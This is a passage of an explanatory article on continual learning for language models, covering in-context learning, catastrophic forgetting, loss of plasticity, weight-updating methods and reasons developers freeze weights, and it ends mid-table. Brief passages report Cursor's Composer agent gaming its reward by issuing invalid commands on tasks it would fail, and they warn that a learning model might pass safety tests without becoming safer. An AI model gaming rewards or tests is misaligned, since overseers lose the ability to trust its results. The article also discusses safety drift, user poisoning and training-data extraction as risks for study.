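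To find out what the trained network was tracking, they trained a second network to convert an ideal player's state into the trained network's state, and a third to do the reverse. The outputs from the converted states were close to the originals, which suggests that the trained network was tracking something equivalent to the counts. Untrained networks showed no such resemblance. These problems are tiny compared with a job, but they show that a network can learn with fixed weights, and that on some tasks no system could learn better.

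### How language models learn in context

Large language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to let the calculation at each token draw on all earlier tokens. The text in the context serves as the state. Dorovatas and colleagues describe in-context learning as attention changing the output of every layer depending on the input. Pretraining also resembles meta-learning, since each document is a new task and a model that uses the opening paragraphs well will predict the later ones better.

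*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains part of how a model can learn from earlier text while its weights stay fixed. It describes components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okonkwo" once, the next "Mrs" makes "Okonkwo" more likely. Induction heads form during a short stretch early in training, when the model's ability to use earlier text also jumps. Removing them from small models removes much of that ability, but the evidence for large models is less direct.

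Transformers can also estimate quantities, not just copy names. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on lists of number pairs (x, y), where a hidden linear formula had produced each y. Given a list from a formula not used in training, plus a new x, a trained transformer predicted y about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method.

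In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) then compared the predictions of such transformers with those of known methods. Depending on the transformer's depth and the noise in the data, the predictions matched gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, and those of large transformers came close to the Bayesian answer. Developers use gradient descent to train weights, so a frozen network can, in effect, run something like its own training procedure on its input.

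The requirement that the real task be among the training tasks is also looser in practice than in the theory. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on different numbers of linear formulas. Transformers trained on few formulas behaved as if no others could exist, but those trained on enough formulas also handled new ones, and did better on these than a Bayesian predictor that treated only the training formulas as possible.

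It is harder to judge how far this carries over to full-sized language models. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the answers in a prompt's worked examples with random ones, and their models' accuracy on classification tasks barely fell. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to recognise a kind of task they could already do, which is a limited form of learning.

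Google reported in 2024 that a later model, Gemini 1.5, learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred sentence pairs placed in its context. It did about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) examined this sort of result and traced nearly all of the gain to the example sentences and very little to the explanations of grammar. The models still learned from those examples while their weights stayed fixed.

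### The big world hypothesis

Learning with fixed weights depends on training having prepared the network for the kind of world it meets, and on the state having room for what the network needs to remember. Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, that the world is far too complex for any agent to model accurately, gives reason to doubt both assumptions. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton argues for the hypothesis on the grounds that the world contains many other agents. In his view, the best an agent can do is keep an approximation "tuned to the part of the world we're in" and revise it when it moves elsewhere.

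Limited memory is a reason to keep learning even if nothing in the world changes. For example, a courier might be able to remember only ten door codes at a time, in a city with a thousand buildings whose codes stay the same for years. If she memorises ten codes permanently, she can open 1% of the city's doors. But she works on one street of ten buildings each week, so if she replaces last week's codes with this week's, she can open nearly every door she comes to after her first visit to each building.

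The hypothesis also undercuts the Bayesian account of learning, which starts from a list of possible worlds and rules some of them out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent smaller than its environment cannot store even one exact description of it, so the true world is never on the list and the agent needs some other way to reason. Leung's *Learning in a Small/Big World* finds that the best way to learn with limited memory is almost Bayesian when the world has few possible states relative to that memory, but differs significantly when it has many. Habits such as ignoring correlations, which are never optimal in a small world, can become optimal in a big one.

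### A learner with one number

Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, tested the courier's strategy on probably the smallest possible learner. An agent moves at random among twenty positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one, and occasionally observes the colour of the region it is in. Its task is to predict the chance that it will see black, and its entire memory is one number, w, which it converts to a probability.

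The world never changes and is half black, so the best fixed prediction is 50%. Koop measured errors by a standard score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the colour it saw, averaged over many looks. The 50% prediction scores 0.69, where lower is better. The adaptive agent changed its number after each look according to the rule

w ← w + α × (colour seen − prediction)

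where black counts as 1 and white as 0, and α sets how strongly the agent reacts. With a suitable α, its score was 0.10 when it looked up on 80% of steps, 0.24 at 50% and 0.45 at 20%. A score of 0.10 is what an agent would get if it always gave about 90% to the right colour. Both agents stored a single number, but the adaptive one used its number for the region it was in. Overreacting did harm, as agents with a very large α scored worse than the fixed prediction.

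Koop also compared two programs that played the board game Go on a five-by-five board. Both judged positions with the same features and the same number of weights. One learned general weights from 250,000 practice games and kept them fixed. The other started each game from nearly nothing and, before every move, learned from 10,000 practice games against itself, played from the current position. The program that kept learning won between 62.5% and 86.5% of 200 games, depending on how detailed the features were, and used less than half the computing time. Sutton, Koop and Silver first published these results in 2007 in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, which challenged the common belief that continued learning matters only when the world changes.

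The two programs in the Go match had equal memory, but only one practised during play. Some of its advantage therefore came from computation on the current position, which a program with fixed weights could also do by searching ahead. David Silver, who had written the Go program, later combined both kinds of learning. Against the established program GnuGo on its weakest setting, a version with only general weights won 5% of games, one with only game-by-game weights won 18%, and one with both won 32%.

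The experiment with one number is ambiguous in an even more basic way. Koop calls w a parameter, so the agent that changes it looks like a system that updates its weights. But the rule for changing w stays fixed, and so does α. In Mikulik and colleagues' notation, w is the state s and the update rule is g, so the same agent is a fixed network with a changing state. Under either description, the result shows that a small learner gains by continually replacing what it has stored.

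### What has to keep changing

Researchers in continual reinforcement learning have turned the big world idea into definitions and theorems, and these have the same ambiguity. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a continual problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) applies the definition to systems in use. Checkers is not a continual problem for the program that solved the game in 2007, since further practice cannot improve its results. But most deployed systems face worlds too complex for any fixed strategy they could find. A ride-hailing service, for instance, changes the problem with each decision, because sending a driver to one passenger moves the driver away from others. Behdin and colleagues argue that if such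 a system still receives a reliable signal of how well it is doing, the best version of it will keep learning from that signal.

Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on which behaviours are treated as basic, a set that Abel and colleagues call the basis. A continual learner keeps searching through combinations of these behaviours and never settles on one. For example, a slot-machine player might keep switching machines because their payouts keep changing. If the basic behaviours are "always pull the left machine" and "always pull the right one", she is a continual learner. If they include "estimate each machine's payout from the latest 50 pulls and choose the higher", she has followed one basic behaviour all along and isn't a continual learner. A language model with fixed weights and a constantly changing context could likewise count as either. Behdin and colleagues accept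 that in-context learning can in principle qualify, but say it remains open whether a limited context is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which past actions led to a reward.

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, offer a version that avoids arbitrary choices about basic behaviours. They write U_t for everything the agent carries from one moment to the next, and update it with each observation X_t:

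U_t = π(U_{t−1}, X_t)

The agent's capacity, c, is the most information about its past that U can hold. They compare the agent's predictions with the best predictions possible from the complete past, and prove that the long-run error has two parts: forgetting, which comes from useful information the agent had and dropped, and implasticity, which comes from useful information in a new observation that the agent failed to take in. If new observations always contain something useful about the future that U lacks, an agent that stops updating U will keep making errors of implasticity for as long as it runs.

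Greater capacity reduces the error without removing it. In one kind of environment they describe, the error is inversely proportional to capacity, so ten times the capacity leaves a tenth of the error. Their example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours. This system can carry out any computation, and an agent that sees only a few of the cells can always gain by remembering more. They allow, though, that an agent may do best to stop learning if every part of the past is equally informative about the future, because swapping old information for new then gains nothing.

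U includes the weights, the context, saved notes and anything else that lasts from one step to the next. The theorem's penalty applies to an agent whose entire U stays fixed. If a model's weights are frozen but its context changes or its file of notes grows, its U still changes.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, derive the limit on the agent from its place in the world instead of setting it by hand. They treat the agent as a pattern inside a larger computation, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that can run any computer program. No agent of finite size can produce every possible behaviour. They give the agent a goal called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable from its past experience, and prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning.

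This result depends largely on the choice of goal. In the version tested, an agent's interactivity is how much better it predicts its own future than a copy of itself that has stopped updating, so an agent that stops updating scores zero by definition. This is a demanding test of continual learning, and ordinary deep networks did badly at it. But keeping a firm's accounts is a different goal, and the proof does not show that an agent would do worse at it if it stopped updating.

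### How much fits in a context

Even if the big world argument leaves open where an agent stores what it learns, a language model's context holds far less than its weights. A model with a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens needs 17 bits to identify each one, so a context of a million tokens holds at most 17 million bits, or roughly 2 megabytes. A trillion weights take up a terabyte, nearly half a million times as much. A model also builds internal tables while it processes a long input, and these can run to many gigabytes. But it calculates them from the tokens with its fixed weights, so they add no information about the user or the world beyond what the tokens and weights already contain.

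A frozen model that learns just through its context can change only a tiny part of the information it holds. That might be enough for some jobs, since much of what a new employee needs is general knowledge that is already in the weights. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that in-context learning might suffice for continual learning. But an employee who reads, hears and writes 30,000 tokens a day would process 15 million in 500 working days, which is 32 megabytes, or fifteen times what a million-token context can hold. Dorovatas and colleagues also note that performance falls as contexts grow, so a model may lose useful recall well before its context is full.

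Storing the material, by contrast, is easy. Forty years of work at the same rate, with 250 working days a year, come to 300 million tokens, or about 640 megabytes. A one-terabyte drive would hold more than 1,500 such records. Even a robot that recorded compressed video at one megabit per second, day and night, would fill only about 4 terabytes a year. External memory therefore removes the storage limit that makes the courier forget last week's street, because she can write all thousand codes in a notebook. Neither a notebook nor a set of weights can hold everything about the world, but she can keep adding pages and correcting old ones.

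### What external memory cannot supply

When a model's weights are fixed, a saved note has no effect on it until some process copies the note into the context. That process needs a cue to pick the right note out of millions.

Suppose an AI accountant writes down in March that a supplier called Halvorsen bills in Canadian dollars. In October its employer asks why freight costs have risen. The March note explains the rise but doesn't mention freight, so a search for "freight" will miss it. A person who had learned the fact might well think of it on seeing Halvorsen's name in the ledger. The AI could find the note by searching for every name it came across, but it would have to do this routinely, without knowing which searches would matter. If training had put the fact in its weights, it would not need to search, though it could still fail to recall the fact.

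Large stores also need upkeep. Dorovatas and colleagues warn that a store of separate notes either grows without limit or must be compressed, which may discard something critical. If the memory is instead a neural network that keeps learning, the problem of forgetting moves to that network. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, similarly object that agents that avoid forgetting by replaying all their past experience need ever-growing storage or computation. They list limited capacity among ten properties that are desirable but not necessary for a continual agent, and they know of no published test in which one agent showed all ten.

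Skills that people can't put into words are harder to record in notes. Javed observes that elite athletes invent private terms for things they do, and sometimes have no name for them. Sutton's example is learning to say "Paris". A teacher can supply the word but not the muscle movements, and Javed adds that if he moved his mouth and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound. Psychologists likewise distinguish declarative memory, which covers facts and events, from the memory behind skills and habits. Dorovatas and colleagues would keep facts and events in a separate store and use their occasional weight updates to refine skills.

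A skill can be hard to describe and still be within a frozen model's reach, because the model's state can hold information that nobody has put into words. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to control a robot hand in simulations that varied friction, size and many other conditions. They then fixed the weights and interfered with the simulated hand, for example by disabling a joint or wiping the network's state. The hand took longer to turn the cube at first, then recovered much of its speed as the state filled with new experience. The network was never given a description of the fault. However, its training had covered a wide range of physical conditions, so it was much better prepared than people who lose proprioception and have to relearn how to walk.

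The size of a skill may matter more than whether anyone can describe it. Suppose a drone has to learn to steer by echoes, as bats do (a task Javed mentions), and that turning echoes into positions takes a network of 10 million weights. At a byte each, those weights hold 10 megabytes, five times what fits in a million-token context. Unless the model's existing weights made a shorter description possible, no set of notes in the context could supply the whole skill at any one step. A frozen model could get around this limit by training a small separate network for the echoes and using it as a tool. The system as a whole would then be learning by changing weights, even though the model's own weights stayed fixed.

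This practical argument for changing weights somewhere applies to skills that are large and unlike anything in training. The big world argument is more general but less specific about the remedy. In a world that changes, or that is too big to store, an agent has to keep learning, so something it carries from one moment to the next has to keep changing. Changing the weights is one way to do this, and none of these results shows that it is the only way.

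## What would it take for a large model to keep learning after release?

Developers can already change a model's weights after release by running the same training program on new text, and a single conversation is enough text for another training step. But that step can damage what the model already knew, and a very long series of steps can leave a network barely able to learn. These problems have different causes, so solving one doesn't solve the other.

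### How one new example damages old knowledge

After each prediction, gradient descent calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. A number called the step size controls how far the weights move.

Suppose a tiny model with two weights predicts how many days a parcel will take. It adds a if the parcel comes from abroad and b if the sender paid for express delivery. It was trained only on express parcels from abroad, which take 2 days, and ended up with a = 1 and b = 1. Then an ordinary parcel from abroad takes 3 days, but the model predicted 1. Only a contributed to that prediction, so only a changes, and after several updates it is close to 3. The model now predicts about 3 days for an ordinary parcel from abroad, but about 4 for an express one, which still takes 2.

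Two weights are enough to predict both kinds of parcel correctly. With a = 3 and b = −1, express delivery saves a day, and training on a mixture of both kinds would have found those values. Training on the single example could not find them, because nothing in that example showed that other predictions also depended on a. Each weight in a large language model affects an enormous number of predictions, so learning one user's filing system can worsen the model's answers about chemistry. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

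*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the classical remedies into four groups, which can be illustrated with the parcel model. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training data, which leads to a = 3 and b = −1. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered before, which protects the express prediction but leaves the ordinary one wrong. Gradient-based methods change the direction of the update so that it interferes less with earlier learning. Here, raising a and lowering b by equal amounts keeps their sum at 2, so the express prediction stays the same while the ordinary one rises to 3. Architecture-based methods give the new task its own weights, such as a third weight, c, that the model adds only for ordinary post.

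All of these methods have drawbacks. Replay needs the old data. Methods that steer the update need a growing record of which directions matter to earlier tasks. Separate weights take up space, and the system needs a way to determine when to use them.

The evidence on how badly large language models forget is mixed. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues write in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) that large pretrained models have shown less tendency to forget than earlier networks. But one study in Hou and colleagues' survey found that domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as developers kept fine-tuning a model (training it further on a narrower set of data). Among models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined more steeply. Another study found that some of the apparent loss was recoverable, because the model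 still had the knowledge but had stopped responding in the way the old task required. Freezing the model's lowest layers largely prevented this change in its responses.

Forgetting also depends on the data. The survey describes a way to continue pretraining on new text by mixing in a small share of the old text and using a step size that starts low and rises again. Models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned the new text this way and forgot almost none of the old. So a developer with plenty of varied text and access to the original data doesn't need to retrain from scratch. Learning from one person's conversations is much harder, because they are few, similar to one another, and arrive in order.

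### How long training uses up the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, its capacity to learn anything new, even when forgetting is acceptable. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this with a long series of equally difficult tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024).

The experimenters used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 categories of 700 images each. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats from houses in one task and stop signs from school buses in the next. The 1,000 categories allow about half a million pairs. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 small images, going through them 250 times in batches of 100, which made 3,000 updates. The experimenters then tested it on 200 images it had not seen. Before each new task, they reset the connections to the two output units so that the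 answers to the previous task could not interfere.

On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, after some 6 million updates, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only simple distinctions, and in some cases they did worse. Changing the step size changed when the decline began but did not prevent it. The results are averages over 30 runs.

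In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, then fifteen, up to 100. It kept training on the old kinds as well, to distinguish lost plasticity from forgetting. At first it did better than a fresh network trained on the same images, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

The worst failure was in a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the standard algorithm did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the robot failed every attempt. Keeping the task constant doesn't prevent this, because the robot's behaviour changes as it learns, which changes the data it receives.

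Many of the networks' units had gone dormant, others had become near copies of each other, and the weights had often grown large. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. If that happens for every example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights have no effect, so gradient descent doesn't adjust them and the unit stays dormant. Random starting weights give the units a variety of roles, but training reduces that variety and doesn't restore it. Several standard training aids, including the optimiser Adam, made the loss of plasticity (the ability to keep learning) worse.

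Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding variety. It performs an ordinary update and then does the following for each hidden layer:

1. It adds 1 to each unit's age and revises a running estimate of how much the unit contributes: u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights), where h is the unit's output.
2. It counts the units older than a set age, multiplies the count by a very small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
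3. When the total passes 1, it finds the old enough unit with the lowest u, gives it new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights, its u and its age to zero, and takes 1 off the total.

Setting the outgoing weights to zero keeps the new unit from disturbing what the network has already learned. It also leaves the unit with no measured contribution at first, so the algorithm protects it until it reaches the set age. Replacement is very slow. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

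That was enough to remove the loss of plasticity in this experiment. Continual backpropagation also did best on the pairs of photographs, and when combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it kept the ant improving throughout. The penalty alone, an old and simple technique, kept the photograph network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, so a new algorithm may not be necessary in some cases.

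It is hard to tell how soon a language model would lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of such models impossible in 2024, because one training run costs millions of dollars. In their tests on handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, though even the largest lost some. They also say that training on a small number of tasks may cause no loss. A model updated a few times a year could well keep its plasticity, while one that updated itself after every conversation might not.

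### A separate step size for each weight

Continual backpropagation keeps a network able to learn, but ordinary gradient descent still changes the weights that old knowledge depends on. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes combining new random units with a separate step size for every weight, which the system would learn from experience. Most step sizes would become tiny, so one new example would barely change most of the network.

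In the parcel model, after thousands of express parcels the system would treat a as reliable and give it a small step size. The ordinary parcel would then barely change a, which protects the old prediction but leaves the new one wrong. A new unit that happened to respond only to ordinary post could have a large step size, and its weight, c, could rise to 2. The model would then predict 1 + 2 = 3 days for the ordinary parcel and still predict 2 for the express one. The network would need both small step sizes on reliable weights, to limit forgetting, and new units, to keep learning.

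In 1992, Sutton described one way to learn a step size. If successive examples keep pushing a weight in the same direction, the steps have been too small, so the method enlarges them. If the pushes keep reversing, the weight is overshooting, so the method shrinks the steps.

Javed doubts that developers could start updating an existing model this way. The algorithms learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so he would train a new foundation model with them. He says many researchers explored similar ideas between 2016 and 2018, but for a known set of problems, whereas Oak Lab wants a method that works on a single stream of experience. Sutton hopes to have the method working in the next couple of years. So far, the support for the proposal consists of smaller experiments and the argument that each part fixes a known fault.

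### Methods for updating language models

Other researchers have found ways to change only a small part of a language model. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one of a model's 22 layers with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, each of four parallel lookups draws on only 32 slots. Updating every slot that a new fact used still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore gave each slot a score:

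score = (the slot's share of the lookups for the new material) × log(1,001 / (1 + n))

where n is the number of batches, out of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, that used the slot. A slot that every batch used gets log(1), which is zero, however much the new fact relies on it. A slot that none of them used gets the largest multiplier, about 6.9. The training program then changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main test.

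That test taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then measured how well it answered a different set of questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% after low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The LoRA weights still take part in every prediction, which may be why freezing the rest did not help more. With the sparse method, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts.

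*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to pretrained models. The models learned quickly and forgot little, whereas full fine-tuning taught them less and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning. This is some evidence against Javed's view that continual learners need training from scratch, although looking up facts is easier than acquiring new skills.

Self-distillation uses a model's in-context learning to train its weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) run the same model in two roles. The teacher sees a question and an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes a response, and the training program compares the probabilities that the two give each word. Suppose the question is where an earthquake struck in 2025. If the teacher, which has seen the answer, gives "Mandalay"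 a probability of 90% and the student gives it 5%, the program shifts the student's weights to make "Mandalay" more likely.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate text it would never have written, which takes large changes to its weights. In this method, the student model trains on its own responses, and the teacher's suggestions stay close to what the student would have said anyway. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned in turn to answer chemistry questions, use software tools and reason about medical cases. It kept each skill while learning the next, whereas under ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training on another began.

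The student can also use what it has learned more flexibly. The researchers trained models on articles about natural disasters of 2025 and then asked indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. Models trained with self-distillation answered 98% correctly, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation, though, and some forgetting remains. It also depends on the model being good at learning in context. With 3 billion parameters the teacher was too weak, and ordinary fine-tuning did better. The gain from self-distillation was four points at 7 billion parameters and seven at 14 billion, so in this case scale made it easier to update the weights.

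Test-time training updates a model's weights as it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a model predicts each next token of a document, as in pretraining, and takes a gradient step on its errors about every 1,000 tokens. It can look back directly at only about the last 8,000 tokens, and it retains older information only in the changed weights. The steps change one kind of layer, and only in the last quarter of the network. The blocks that change also have a second layer that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

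A small demonstration in the same work supports Javed's view of training. The researchers let a simple network that could not look back at earlier text update its weights as it read. After ordinary training, the updates barely helped. When the network had been trained to do well after such updates, it predicted text almost as well as a network that could look back at everything. The design was the same in both cases, so the difference came from training the network to learn as it read.

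With a context of 128,000 tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model using the full method predicted text at least as well as a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast, though it was far worse at recalling an exact string from earlier in the text. But Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nested Learning* that what a model learns through this kind of training disappears when the context does. They class it as in-context learning that uses weights as its memory. The model resets when the session ends, so next week's conversation starts from the same weights as this week's.

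Nested learning is an attempt to connect short-term and long-term memory. It describes a standard transformer as having only two speeds, because attention adapts to every token and the layers that store knowledge from pretraining never change after release. Nested learning puts a chain of layers between these extremes, each updating at its own interval, for example every 16, 250 or 4,000 tokens. A passing detail mainly affects the fastest layer, which soon overwrites it, while a recurring pattern also builds up in the slower ones. If the fast layer loses something useful, the model can partly recover it from a slow one.

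In one test, a model learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it largely forgot the first language when it learned the second. A version with three speeds did nearly as well as when learning one language alone. The largest models built entirely on this design have about 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He thinks a human-level learner would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it is solving. Behrouz also doubts that the design is enough by itself.

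Hava Siegelmann's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst wants to build AI that learns continually and uses little energy. Ordinary neural networks recompute all their units at every step, whether or not the task needs them. The group's Asynchronous Neural Turing networks recompute only the units each step requires, and researchers can still train them by gradient descent, which has been difficult with earlier brain-like designs. UMass Amherst's *Next-Gen AI Can Learn Continuously* puts the potential energy saving at "orders of magnitude" but doesn't report measured energy use or the size of any network the group has tested.

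The energy saving would come from running the network, because a unit does not change its weights when it recomputes its output. That saving alone would not prevent forgetting, and the announcement lists better real-time continual learning among the group's next steps. Energy efficiency and continual learning are still connected, because a system that uses few units for each task also has fewer weights to change when it learns. This is why Lin and colleagues could teach a model a fact by altering 500 slots out of a million.

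### When an update costs less than rereading

Bell and colleagues give the computation needed to process long inputs as one reason to keep fine-tuning models. A frozen model has to process its notes at every call, while fine-tuning on them happens once. Whether fine-tuning takes less computation overall depends on how often the model uses the material and how much of it each question needs.

Reading one token once makes a convenient unit of cost. Training on a token costs about three units, because the backward calculation that finds the gradients takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Models also need to see new material many times. Shenfeld and colleagues' training questions about the disaster articles came to about five times the length of the articles. If a company used their method on a 100,000-token manual, and if four passes through the questions were enough (an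 assumption), the cost would be

100,000 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2.5 = 15 million units

where the 2.5 is the extra cost of self-distillation. The table compares this with ways of giving the same manual to a frozen model.

| How the frozen model uses the manual | Units per question | Questions before the update is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads all of it | 100,000 | 150 |
| Rereads it at a tenth of the price, from stored calculations | 10,000 | 1,500 |
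| Searches it and reads the 1,000 most relevant tokens | 1,000 | 15,000 |

The middle row reflects a common discount. A provider can store the internal tables that a model builds while reading, and Anthropic has charged a tenth of its normal price for input it can reuse this way.

For a single user who asks 20 questions a day, the update would take about a week to break even with full rereading and about two years to break even with searching. By then the manual would probably be out of date. For a firm with 1,000 such users, the update would break even within a day in every row. Updates therefore compare best with the alternatives when many people use the material and it rarely changes.

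For a short personal fact, putting a note in the input takes far fewer units than training the model on it. Lin and colleagues' method fills a batch with 64 paraphrases of each fact, padded to 64 tokens each, so one training step takes about 12,000 units. A 20-token note would use fewer units in total until the model had read it about 600 times, even without the discount.

The table leaves out the fact that a standard transformer needs more computation per token as a single text gets longer, because it checks every earlier token each time it processes a new one. Tandon and colleagues' model uses a constant amount of computation per token, so its advantage grows with the length of the text. It would have no advantage on a text of under 8,000 tokens, because it could look back at the whole text anyway and the updates would be extra computation.

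Personal weights also cost more to run. A chip can answer many people's questions together because the model uses the same weights for all of them. If each of a million users had a separate copy of a trillion weights, the copies would fill a million terabytes, and the chips would have to keep switching between them. LoRA is a cheaper way to personalise a model, since each set of LoRA weights takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. According to Transformer, the method suits small adjustments but cannot handle large changes in skill.

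### What companies update

The clearest examples of models being updated after release are Cursor's Tab and Composer. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and is trained on whether programmers accept or ignore its suggestions. Cursor reported in September 2025 that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

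At that volume, Cursor receives roughly 25 to 33 million requests between one update and the next. A batch this large and varied gives some protection against forgetting, much as the mixture of parcels did. But a programmer who wants Tab to learn an unusual convention has to outweigh everyone else's habits. Javed wants to teach his own version of a model without having to "fight with 100,000 other people". Cursor calls its method online reinforcement learning, but the model does not learn from each experience as it arrives, or from one person's stream.

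In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for its coding agent, Composer, that could produce an improved version as often as every five hours. Cursor had been discarding cases in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those cases as failures. A company that releases several versions a day has only hours to notice such problems.

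The large laboratories' general assistants are frozen models, and Hou and colleagues (August 2026) describe deployed models as being revised in successive versions. Business customers can have some weights of their own. Google's Vertex AI service, for example, lets them adapt its Gemini models with LoRA, but they choose the training data and start the process themselves.

### Why developers keep weights fixed on purpose

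Even if a developer could completely prevent forgetting, it might still freeze its models, partly because of safety testing. Developers currently evaluate a model after freezing it, so the results apply to the model people use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Users object when it refuses requests, many with good reason, so it gradually refuses less. After six months, the test results no longer apply to the assistant, although nobody has attacked it.

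Experiments support the worry about refusals. Hou and colleagues describe a benchmark in which models learned a sequence of new tasks after their safety training and lost some of both their safety behaviour and their ability to follow instructions. Later updates change the same weights that safety training changed, so a model can lose its safety training just as it can lose anything else it learned earlier.

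The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it needs retesting, logging what it has learned, and keeping the parts responsible for safety separate from the parts that learn. Nested learning and test-time training already have fixed parts, but it is hard to guarantee that a refusal depends only on them. A model that learned from constant retesting might also learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

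Users could also corrupt a learning model deliberately. Transformer warns that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay from Twitter within a day of release because users had got it to post racist messages. A company can screen a large batch of data before training on it, but it has much less chance to do so if the model learns from each message as it arrives.

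Learning after release also creates a privacy risk, because a model that learned from one customer's contracts might reproduce them for a competitor. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 and recovered hundreds of passages of its training text, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. Each passage had appeared in only one training document. Updating weights that all customers share would not prevent such leaks. Separate weights for each customer would, but each set would have to be stored and run.

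Notes are also much easier to delete. If a user asks a company to erase what it knows about her, the company can remove her entries from a database, but no one knows how to reliably remove information from a model's weights. The company could go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on her data, but would then have to retrain it on everything it had since learned from everyone else.

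## How do fixed and updating models compare in experiments?

Changing a model's weights after release requires more testing and storage and creates privacy risks, so a developer needs to know what she would gain. Most published experiments don't show this, because researchers usually compare either ways of updating weights or ways of writing prompts, but not both. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, compares both kinds of method on the same tests.

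### Eight methods on one model

The main model is Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It receives new material in a fixed series of stages, and between stages a method may change the weights, the prompt, a set of notes or nothing. Within each test, every method gets the same computing budget per stage.

| Family | Method | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt editing | GEPA | The model's standing instructions, keeping the versions that score best |
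| Prompt editing | ACE | A written playbook of advice |
| Supervised training | Fine-tuning | All the weights, to imitate correct answers |
| Supervised training | Self-distillation | All the weights, with a pull towards the model's own previous behaviour |
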